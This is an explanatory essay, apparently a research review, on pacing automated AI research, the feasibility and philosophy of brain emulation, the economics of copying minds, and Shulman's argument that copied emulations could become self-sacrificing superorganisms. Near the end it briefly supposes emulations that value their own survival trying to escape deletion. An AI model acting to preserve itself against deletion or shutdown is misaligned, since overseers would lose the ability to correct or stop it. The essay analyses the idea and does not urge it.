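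That grade covers only the early, less dramatic part of the scenario, mostly the period before the speed-up that METR measured. In *AI 2027*, the company's existing AI has doubled the pace of its research on algorithms by January 2027, and a newer model can triple it. METR's estimate for October 2026 is not far from that doubling, although METR measured how quickly models improved, which also depends on compute and data. Nobody can yet grade the important predictions, which are about later in 2027, when research in the scenario speeds up far more.

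### Proposals to slow the loop down

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that strong political opposition might appear once superhuman AI seemed close. He also thought there was no natural stopping point along the way at which opponents could plausibly say that AI should go no further. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to propose setting stopping points deliberately.

In its June report, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause the development of the most advanced AI. The company expected to join a pause if other leading developers also did so in a way that everyone could verify. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

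In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and in November he gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause but proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let governments block dangerous training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

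The wait would set a minimum time between generations, so there could be no more than about four to six major rounds of improvement a year, however quickly AI could do the research. That would rule out a takeoff in which many generations of AI follow one another within days. The wait wouldn't limit how much each generation improved, and a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, depending on what the law counted as "much stronger". Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much AI abilities may increase in a given period.

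Any such limit needs a clear definition, and Field and colleagues' interviews show why that is difficult. Researchers disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" for AI research. One forecaster argued that the more exactly you define a limit, the less closely it matches the danger you want to prevent. Almost everyone preferred to start by making companies disclose more.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Chan and colleagues, who support new ways to control the pace, also warn that a government could misuse them to slow down every company except its favourite.

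A company that waits also loses ground if its rivals don't. A developer four months ahead would lose at least half its lead in a single wait of 60 to 90 days, and all of it in two. An agreement to wait would therefore need reliable inspections, and Anthropic's June report points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

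## Can a human mind be copied into a computer?

Developers can already copy a trained AI model. To copy a human mind, someone would first have to emulate the person's brain, and nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal. Biologists have had a wiring map of one tiny worm's nervous system since 1986 but still can't simulate everything the worm does.

### The 2008 plan

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap for emulation after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They divided the work into three stages:

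1. *Scanning.* Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. *Translation.* Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. It also estimates the properties that affect how each cell responds.
3. *Simulation.* A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a robot or to a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

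The plan depends on finding the right level of detail. To emulate an old games console, a programmer has to reproduce what its chips do with ones and zeros, but can ignore the electrons. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid has no such level, because what happens at the smallest scale keeps changing what happens at the largest. The two acknowledge that emulation may be impossible if brains are like that.

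The table gives some of their estimates for running a human brain at its normal speed. Each row adds detail to the one above it.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of each group | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
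| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of signalling and other chemicals | 1 million | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Single molecules | Position and speed of every molecule | 310 trillion | 10<sup>43</sup> |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolome. Emulating the metabolome takes ten million times as much computing power, about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second compared with 10<sup>18</sup> for a spiking network. The Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, which cost about $600 million, passed 10<sup>18</sup> in 2022. That fits the more cautious of the roadmap's two projections, which implied that a billion-dollar machine would reach that speed around 2023. The same projection gives about 2049 for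 10<sup>22</sup> and 2068 for 10<sup>25</sup>.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the connections between chips now limit large brain models more than processing speed does. One leading AI chip could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a whole mouse brain, but holding the model in memory would take about four to seven chips.

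### How much of a brain has anyone mapped?

Neuroscientists call a complete wiring map of a nervous system a connectome. They have finished connectomes only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | 290 million | Complete maps of several individuals |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | 860,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way in 2025 |
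| Fruit fly | About 167,000 | 520,000 | Complete maps of brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1,200 | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | – | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 percent of the brain |

Two of the fly maps came out in 2026. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) describes one by teams at Harvard and Princeton, which joins an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the other, a map of a male fly, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. In *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research, which worked on the male map, called it the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central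 nervous system*, and 12 percent of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently from those in the female brain.

Even between worms of the same sex and age, 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can vary. A standard map of the species therefore can't replace a scan of the individual you want to copy.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. In the next mouse projects, researchers aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

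Brain maps have become much cheaper, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping each neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of a human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes, though new compression methods can shrink such files up to 128-fold.

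In 2014, Bostrom thought brain emulation could arrive very roughly by mid-century, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). Sandberg gave it even odds by 2064. The notes also describe a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the most cited AI researchers chose emulation, but 46 percent of participants at conferences on general AI did. The most cited researchers look right so far, since AI has advanced considerably without a map of any mammal's brain.

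### Worms and flies in software

A wiring map can test emulation only if someone runs a model based on it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls but can't yet learn or do most of the other things a worm does. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and moves its virtual body towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its builders adjusted the properties of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than taking those properties from the wiring map.

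In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a simulated body. The model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, and it exchanges signals with the body every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust lands on the fly, for example, the program activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the activity spreads through the brain model to neurons that trigger grooming.

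The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model controls the body through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into steps. The virtual fly's vision barely affects its behavior, and the model largely omits learning, hunger and hormones.

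About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that the walking proved little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The body walked. Since a worm has no legs, the skill must have come from the training. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that his company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

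The fly's wiring still contains information about behaviour. Before Eon gave Shiu's brain model a body, the model had correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits work. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this one of the field's main successes, though Shiu is one of the five people who wrote their report.

A model can also imitate a brain without a map of its wiring. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. Such a model might predict brain activity well and still be only a simulation, which matches results without reproducing their causes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one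 up.

### What does a wiring map leave out?

An electron microscope shows where neurons meet, but reveals little about how strongly one neuron affects another, which chemicals pass between them or how their connection changes with experience. Two brains with the same wiring could therefore behave differently.

Experiments on the worm provide good evidence of this. Researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because some chemicals carry messages between neurons that share no synapse. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry many of these messages.

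The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) builds on such findings in *Everything and More*. Serotonin, dopamine and similar chemicals can switch a whole circuit on or off, and in the worm they affect every neuron and synapse. A drug can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum argues that emulation attracted people because it would let them copy a brain without understanding it. If the copy must also include the brain's chemistry, perhaps molecule by molecule, emulation becomes far harder than its supporters hoped. The physicist Richard Jones has also argued that a simulation would have to model the brain down to its molecules, and that this makes it infeasible.

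Mandelbaum makes a strong case that wiring alone isn't enough, but the roadmap didn't assume it was. Most of the workshop participants already expected to need more than a wiring map, and some of the levels of detail they favoured include ion channels and chemical concentrations. Tracking the concentration of serotonin in each part of a neuron is far easier than tracking every molecule of it. Mandelbaum's drug example shows that the model must include chemistry, but the scan may not need to record the exact amounts present at death. People keep their memories and character through sleep, coffee and anaesthetics, all of which change brain chemistry, so an emulation might be able to start from typical concentrations.

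Synapse strengths, which probably hold much of what a person has learned, are a harder problem. Researchers hope to learn how a synapse's appearance relates to its strength in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. They are also developing expansion microscopy, which makes preserved tissue swell so that light microscopes can show both the wiring and particular proteins. Nobody has shown that either method can recover enough detail to copy a mind.

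A good test would start with the worm. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in turn to learn how each responds to the others, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. A model built from the results should then predict the effects of stimulation that wasn't in its data. Researchers could also scramble the model's wiring and run it again. If its predictions were just as accurate, the wiring map would be adding little to them.

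Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a test closer to the purpose of emulation. Researchers would train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the model retains the training. Suppose one fly learns to avoid the smell of bananas and another learns to avoid vinegar. If the two emulations avoid the right smells without further training, the scans have captured individual memories. Repeating the test with more or less detail would help show how much the model needs.

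### Would an emulation be conscious?

Even if engineers solve all this, and an emulation of your sister talks, jokes and worries exactly as she did, we could still ask whether it feels anything.

A faithful emulation of a human mind would be conscious according to two of the main theories that Mandelbaum discusses. The higher-order theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it. The global workspace theory holds that information is conscious when many processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. Both define consciousness by what a system does, and the emulation would do the same things as the original mind. Biological theories, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, tie consciousness to the physical machinery of neurons. If they are right, the emulation could feel nothing even while describing its grief perfectly.

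Block relies partly on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without the signal, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that they consciously saw all the letters, although most were never available to report, so being conscious of something can't be the same as having it available to report. But even if he is right, it doesn't follow that consciousness needs living cells. The brain must have stored the other letters briefly, or the signal would not have helped, and an emulation would store them too. Mandelbaum thinks the biological theory is still a serious possibility, though he doesn't endorse it.

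In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers argued that a computer emulation of a brain could be conscious. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, someone with hardly any experience left would still sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers thought it far more plausible that consciousness would remain throughout.

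A defender of the biological theory can accept that consciousness would fade. The person would go on saying the same things because the devices send the same signals to the mouth. Chalmers shows that the theory has a strange consequence, but not that it is false. Questioning the emulation wouldn't settle the matter either, since both sides expect it to give the same answers as the original person.

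### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious emulation might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagined a harmless scan that leaves the original, BioDave, alive while an emulation, DigiDave, starts up in a computer. Both remember Dave's childhood, but BioDave can be hungry when DigiDave isn't, so they are two people and can't both be Dave. BioDave is the obvious candidate because he has Dave's body and brain. If DigiDave is a new person in this case, it is hard to see why he would be Dave if the scan had killed BioDave.

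Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose doctors replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, while he goes on working and seeing his friends. There is no month in which he seems to die and someone else takes over, yet at the end his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers found both arguments compelling, and wrote that he would be happy to upload if he could do it gradually.

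The puzzle gets worse if a scan destroys Dave's brain and technicians start two copies from the same file. Neither copy has a better claim to be Dave. If either alone would have been Dave, it seems odd that he should die because a second copy also worked. Robert Nozick's theory accepts roughly that result, because it holds that a person continues as whoever is their closest continuation, and if two are tied, the person doesn't continue as either. Derek Parfit concluded instead that identity isn't what matters. In his view, Dave should care whether someone will have his memories and character, and there is nothing wrong with two people having them. Dave could then regard the double copying as about as good as survival, even though there is no answer to which copy he will be.

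Anyone who hopes to survive through emulation needs the emulation to be conscious and to preserve what matters in survival. A person who agrees to a destructive scan loses everything if the emulation feels nothing, or if it is merely a stranger with the same memories. Nobody could find out by asking the emulation, because it would say that the person had survived whether or not this was true.

Moral status depends much more on consciousness than on identity. If an emulation can suffer, it is wrong to torment it whether or not it is Dave. The same would apply to an emulated mouse, and to early human emulations whose faults left them in distress and unable to explain what was wrong.

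An emulation can do a person's job if it matches that person's behaviour. One of the roadmap's measures of success is an emulation that can do every task in a normal human job, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that reaching it requires no strong assumptions about the nature of mind. Mandelbaum doubts this because he thinks desire may require feeling, in which case emulations without feelings might have no motives and do nothing. But an emulation that sat idle when the original would have worked would not match the original's behaviour, and engineers could observe this and try to fix it. AI agents already carry out long tasks, although nobody knows whether they feel anything. Copying could therefore affect the economy before philosophers agree about consciousness or anyone scans a brain.

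## How much changes if a capable mind can be copied?

The economics of copying applies to AI models as well as to emulated people, because an employer can pay for work without knowing whether the worker is conscious. It starts from two points Bostrom made. An extra copy costs little beyond its hardware, and it does not need to be trained again, as he had pointed out earlier, in his 1998 paper.

Each person has to be educated separately, but an AI model can be trained once and then copied. Suppose a country spends $300,000 on educating each engineer. Educating a million engineers then costs $300 billion and takes more than twenty years. If a company spends $500 million on training an AI model that can do the same job, the training costs $500,000 per copy when the company runs a thousand copies, and $500 per copy when it runs a million. It can therefore make sense to spend far more on training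 one such mind than anyone would spend on one student.

Developers don't yet get the full benefit Bostrom described. A model usually keeps nothing from the jobs it does, so the developer has to collect the lessons and train a new version, which can then replace every running copy. Faults spread the same way. If a model misreads a certain kind of contract, all its copies will probably misread it too, whereas a million human lawyers would make different mistakes.

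### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson worked out what copying would do to wages. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, he imagined that people would learn to emulate brains before anyone built human-level AI. He later expanded the idea into the book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls an emulation an "em".

In Hanson's world, an employer who needs another worker can copy the best one available, which is profitable as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run. Other employers do the same, so wages fall until an extra copy earns barely enough to cover its computer, power and maintenance. Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about human populations in 1798. Wages have since risen far above subsistence in much of the world because output grew faster than population, but a population of emulations could double in an afternoon.

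Suppose 1,000 accountants in a city each earn $60,000 a year, an emulated accountant costs $10,000 a year to run, and each doubling in the number of accountants lowers the wage by 20 percent. The first copy earns about $50,000 a year more than it costs. After four doublings, there are 16,000 accountants earning about $24,600 each, so a copy still earns about $14,600 more than it costs. Copying stops being worthwhile after eight doublings, when 256,000 accountants earn about $10,000 each.

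The wage has fallen by five-sixths, to $10,000, but the city's total spending on accountants has risen from $60 million to nearly $2.6 billion. Human accountants now compete for the same wage, which may not pay their rent. If computing became half as expensive, employers would make more copies until the wage halved. The emulations would be no worse off, because their living costs would have halved too.

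More workers would soon need more machines and buildings. Hanson expected emulations to make those too, so the economy could grow about as fast as factories can build more factories. He concluded that it might double every month or so, based on estimates of how long machine tools take to produce their own weight in new tools. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,100-fold in a year, and a $1,000 investment that grew with it would be worth about $4.1 million. People with no investments and no job would need charity, insurance or government support.

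### What critics objected to

One objection is that hardly anyone would agree to be copied if the copies had to work hard for little pay. Hanson answered that a few excellent workers would be enough, because their copies could fill most jobs. He expected most emulations to descend from fewer than a thousand people, and those most willing to make copies on these terms would have the most descendants.

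Governments might also ban copying or set a minimum wage for emulations. Hanson thought a ban would have to apply almost everywhere, because any place that allowed copying would quickly outgrow the rest. He argued in 1994 that total wealth would rise, so people would do better to accept emulations, and tax them if necessary, than to try to delay them. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but a weaker one against controls on the most advanced computer chips, which very few factories make.

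Many readers found the scenario horrible. Hanson replied that an emulation on subsistence wages need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and that luxuries cost little in virtual reality. He added that most people in history lived near subsistence and still valued their lives. He also expected employers to make many copies for a few hours' work and then end them, and suggested that emulations might see being ended as forgetting an afternoon. That comparison probably wouldn't reassure a copy that did not want to end, though Hanson could reply that employers would choose minds that accepted it.

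The assumption that emulation would come before human-level AI has held up least well. In the book, Hanson estimated that AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level at its past pace. He based this on researchers' estimates of how far their own fields had come in twenty years, which were typically 5 to 10 percent of the way.

His argument about wages applies wherever the mind came from, as long as a copy can do the job, but it depends on competition. If only three companies own models good enough for some job, they may be able to charge much more than it costs to run them. The money would go to the owners of the models and chips, since an AI model isn't paid.

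### How many AI workers could one company run?

In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla estimated the size of such a workforce in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They counted tokens, the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes. They divided the number OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the number needed to match one person's day of work.

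They first estimated the daily total from the number of chips. They believed OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, then the company's main model. As a check, they estimated that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each. Adding other customers' use brought the total to about 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

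The other half of the calculation is harder because nobody knows how many tokens equal one person's work. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's capacity equal to 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same capacity equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Denain, Ho and Sevilla combined both approaches for their estimate of 7 million.

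Chan and colleagues adapted this method in 2026 to ask how many top AI researchers one developer's chips could replace.

| | Epoch AI (2025) | Chan and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | 19 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| Tokens for one person's day of work | 240,000, or 800,000 to 8 million | 500,000 |
| Number of workers | 7 million | 20 million |
| Range | 400,000 to 300 million | 2 million to 200 million |

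The two results are about different kinds of workers. Epoch AI's count applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. Chan and colleagues imagine future systems as good as the best human researchers and assume, perhaps far too optimistically, that they would cost no more to run than today's. Their figure of 500,000 tokens comes from AI agents that worked on research tasks for up to eight hours, and an agent can use that many tokens without doing a day's worth of expert work. But even if expert-level systems cost a hundred times as much to run, the developer could still have 200,000 of them, compared with the thousands of human researchers at leading companies.

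OpenAI was also using these chips to serve its customers. To put the whole workforce on AI research, it would have had to switch off ChatGPT.

The capacity to run copies has since grown quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. It also reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies this year would pay for 13,000 next year and 169,000 the year after. Few companies will see exactly that increase in copies, because many will spend the savings on better models.

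Some of the pressure on wages that Hanson described is already visible in prices. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 can do it. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The survey doesn't show that those people lost pay or jobs. Even 7 million digital workers would be a small addition to a world workforce of billions, but they would matter much more if their owner put them all to work on AI research, which employs far fewer people.

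### Can more copies replace better minds?

The growth equations that predict an intelligence explosion usually treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the objection seems right, because a thousand students could run more experiments than Radford but might never think of the right one.

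His own model, in which people do the tasks that AI can't, therefore separates two ways AI can improve. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, so raising it is like adding copies.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a laboratory with a fixed human staff. Each figure is the laboratory's research output relative to that of the same staff working without AI. An "AI researcher" is enough computing power to do one person's work on the tasks AI can handle.

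| Share of tasks AI can do | 100 AI researchers per person | 1,000 per person | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 times | 5.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 68 times | 210 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 960 times | 130,000 times |

When AI can do only half the tasks, going from a hundred AI researchers per person to a thousand adds almost nothing, because research is limited by the tasks that only humans can do. When AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, the same increase produces nearly ten times as much research. The table uses Tadepalli's main assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another, a value he took from an earlier economic model. If extra work can't make up for a shortage at all, even unlimited copies would only double research when AI can do 50 percent of the tasks, and multiply it by ten at 90 percent and by a hundred at 99 percent.

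How quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks therefore matters a lot. Tadepalli estimated this from METR's time horizons and the range of task lengths in METR's tests. He calculated that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half the work, three doublings would leave them with about 3 percent. This assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Real research includes short tasks that AI does badly, such as deciding in five minutes whether a result is interesting, so people would probably keep more of the work than he calculated.

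Tadepalli's model also keeps part of the assumption it was meant to remove. Within a single task, it still treats brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work done at lower cost. A system with better judgment than any human about which research to pursue would therefore appear in it only as a more efficient system. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that his model can't describe what happens once AI does all the research.

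The Radford example is weaker evidence against the possibility of an intelligence explosion than it may seem. It shows that a huge number of mediocre AI researchers may achieve little. But if developers ever train a system as good as Radford, they can copy it, and the students in Tadepalli's example become irrelevant. Chan and colleagues point out that if numbers can't replace genius, improving the quality of AI researchers would be worth more than the usual equations imply.

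### How much research can go on at once?

A million copies of an outstanding researcher could get in one another's way. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A bakery that doubles its ovens, staff and flour can bake twice as many loaves, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the useful research, because two teams may write the same paper.

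Standard growth models allow for some duplicated research, but they assume that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that builds robots. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up their work, do it at the same time and combine the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which engineers could use to test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents. If there are more researchers than this technology can support, the extra ones add nothing.

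The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI research labour, the conclusions of the older models stand. If it falls behind that supply but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion can happen, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. We can't use past growth rates to predict which of these will happen, because until now there have rarely been too many researchers.

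A laboratory also can't avoid the problem by testing every idea at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion weights and assumes for simplicity that each weight can take only two values, which gives 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. So researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

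Copies have an advantage in collaborating because they can share code and experimental records directly. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase how many can usefully work together, but expects this increase to happen only once.

Copies also tend to have the same blind spots. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose a researcher has a 1 percent chance of seeing the answer to a problem in any given month. The chance that at least one of a hundred researchers sees it is 63 percent if they think independently, but still 1 percent if they are copies that all think alike. Real copies would fall in between, because they can read different papers and follow different leads. Trammell also expects developers to learn to make them more varied.

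*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that extra copies don't help with truly new ideas, because each insight depends on the one before. That is too strong, as the hundred independent researchers show, but some problems do have to be solved in sequence. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, each of which takes a month at human speed and depends on the previous step. A million copies working at human speed still need ten months, while one copy that thinks fifty times as fast needs about six days.

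Extra speed and extra copies therefore differ in value, even when they produce the same amount of thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at fifty times human thinking speed. They would do as much thinking per hour as 50 million copies at human speed, but would finish a long chain of reasoning far sooner. Bostrom raised an extreme version of this choice in 2003, when he remarked that it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into one great intellect. Experiments would still slow down even the fastest copies, because part of a training run has to wait for earlier calculations to finish.

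Nobody has measured how many AI agents can usefully work on a research problem at once. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed time. The experiment could show when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination lets larger groups make progress.

Some research is easy to divide. Suppose a thousand agents spend 20 hours each searching DNA databases for new enzymes. Together they put in 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, and none has to wait for another's results. But finding out what a new enzyme does would probably take laboratory experiments, and adding more agents wouldn't make the bacteria in those experiments grow faster.

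## Would copies of one mind act as a single organism?

A million copies of one researcher can share notes easily, but they will work as a unit only if they want the same things. Colleagues often fight over money, credit or who should be in charge, but copies might have less to fight about because they start with the same memories and values. The idea that they could become something like a single organism comes from the study of ants, bees and other insects that give up nearly everything for their colonies.

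### What makes an insect colony an organism?

The biologist William Morton Wheeler introduced the word "superorganism" for insect colonies. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* explains that he compared the queen to an egg, which can give rise to every other kind of cell, and the different types of worker to the tissues of a body. *Superorganismal anisogamy* uses a stricter definition, which requires breeding and non-breeding members to have permanently different bodies and to depend on each other.

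It seems odd that natural selection should produce workers with no offspring. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton explained that an animal can also pass on its genes through its relatives. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives Hamilton's rule for a worker that helps to raise its siblings. Helping spreads when:

*b* × *r*<sub>sib</sub> > *c* × *r*<sub>off</sub>

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings the worker raises, and *c* is the number of offspring it gives up. Each *r* is a relatedness, the chance that the worker shares a particular gene with a sibling or an offspring through common descent. Suppose an insect could raise three offspring alone or help its mother raise four extra siblings. Offspring and full siblings both have a relatedness of ½, so helping scores 2 and breeding scores 1.5. If the siblings have a different father from the insect, their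 relatedness is only ¼, so helping scores 1, which is less than breeding.

Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, note that insect colonies with fully sterile workers evolved only where each queen mated with a single male for life. The cells of a body are clones, so they are even more closely related, with a relatedness of 1. Bourke argues that this removes disputes that remain in families. Full siblings may all gain by helping their mother, but if she dies, each would pass on more genes by becoming the new queen than by helping a sister who does. Clones avoid this dispute because the same genes are passed on whichever of them breeds.

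A shared fate matters too. A sterile worker ant can't leave and found her own colony, so her genes survive only if the colony does well. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) showed that worker pupae can even give a signal that gets them killed. When infected with a deadly fungus, the pupae changed their scent, but only when adult workers were there to smell it. The adults then pulled them out of their cocoons, bit them and disinfected them, which killed the pupae before the fungus could spread. Infected queen pupae gave no such signal. Dawson and colleagues found that queen pupae could hold the fungus back, which explains the missing signal more simply than the fact that they might one day breed and so had more to lose.

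Relatedness alone doesn't make a superorganism. Identical twins are clones, but they don't usually die for each other. Human ancestors didn't live in colonies of clones, so natural selection never adapted people to that life. A thousand copies of one woman would each begin with her ordinary human wish to stay alive.

### Shulman's argument

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition could produce the loyalty that copied people would lack at first. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group doesn't need queens or members with different bodies.

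Shulman's argument starts with the profit from deleting copies. People work much better at some times than others. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that file for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer work, a copy could learn what it needed and save itself again, and copies of the new file could each do one part of the job. A group could also teach a million copies in different ways, use the best student as the template for the next round, and delete the rest.

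Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. But some people already share Parfit's view that memories and character matter more than identity. To them, being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before might be no worse than forgetting a day. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a person would survive if their body were destroyed and an exact duplicate built elsewhere. More than a third thought so, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman acknowledges that the question was about a person's successor, not about a copy that is deleted while other copies continue.

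Other people might think that deletion is death and still accept it for a cause, as a soldier might. Even a selfish person has a reason to make her copies loyal to one another. If she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will want each to care about the other.

Competition would then spread these attitudes. Once wages have fallen to the cost of running a copy, as in Hanson's scenario, a small advantage determines who can afford more computers. A loyal lineage that starts with 1 percent of the computers and grows 5 percent more than its rivals in each round of reinvestment would have 57 percent after a hundred rounds.

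The lineage must also stay loyal as its members' experiences diverge. Shulman suggested testing a saved version thoroughly, then replacing each working copy with a fresh one after a short time. Animals that grow from a single cell get a similar reset. Mutations make some of an animal's cells compete with the rest, most dramatically in cancer, but each offspring starts again with matching cells.

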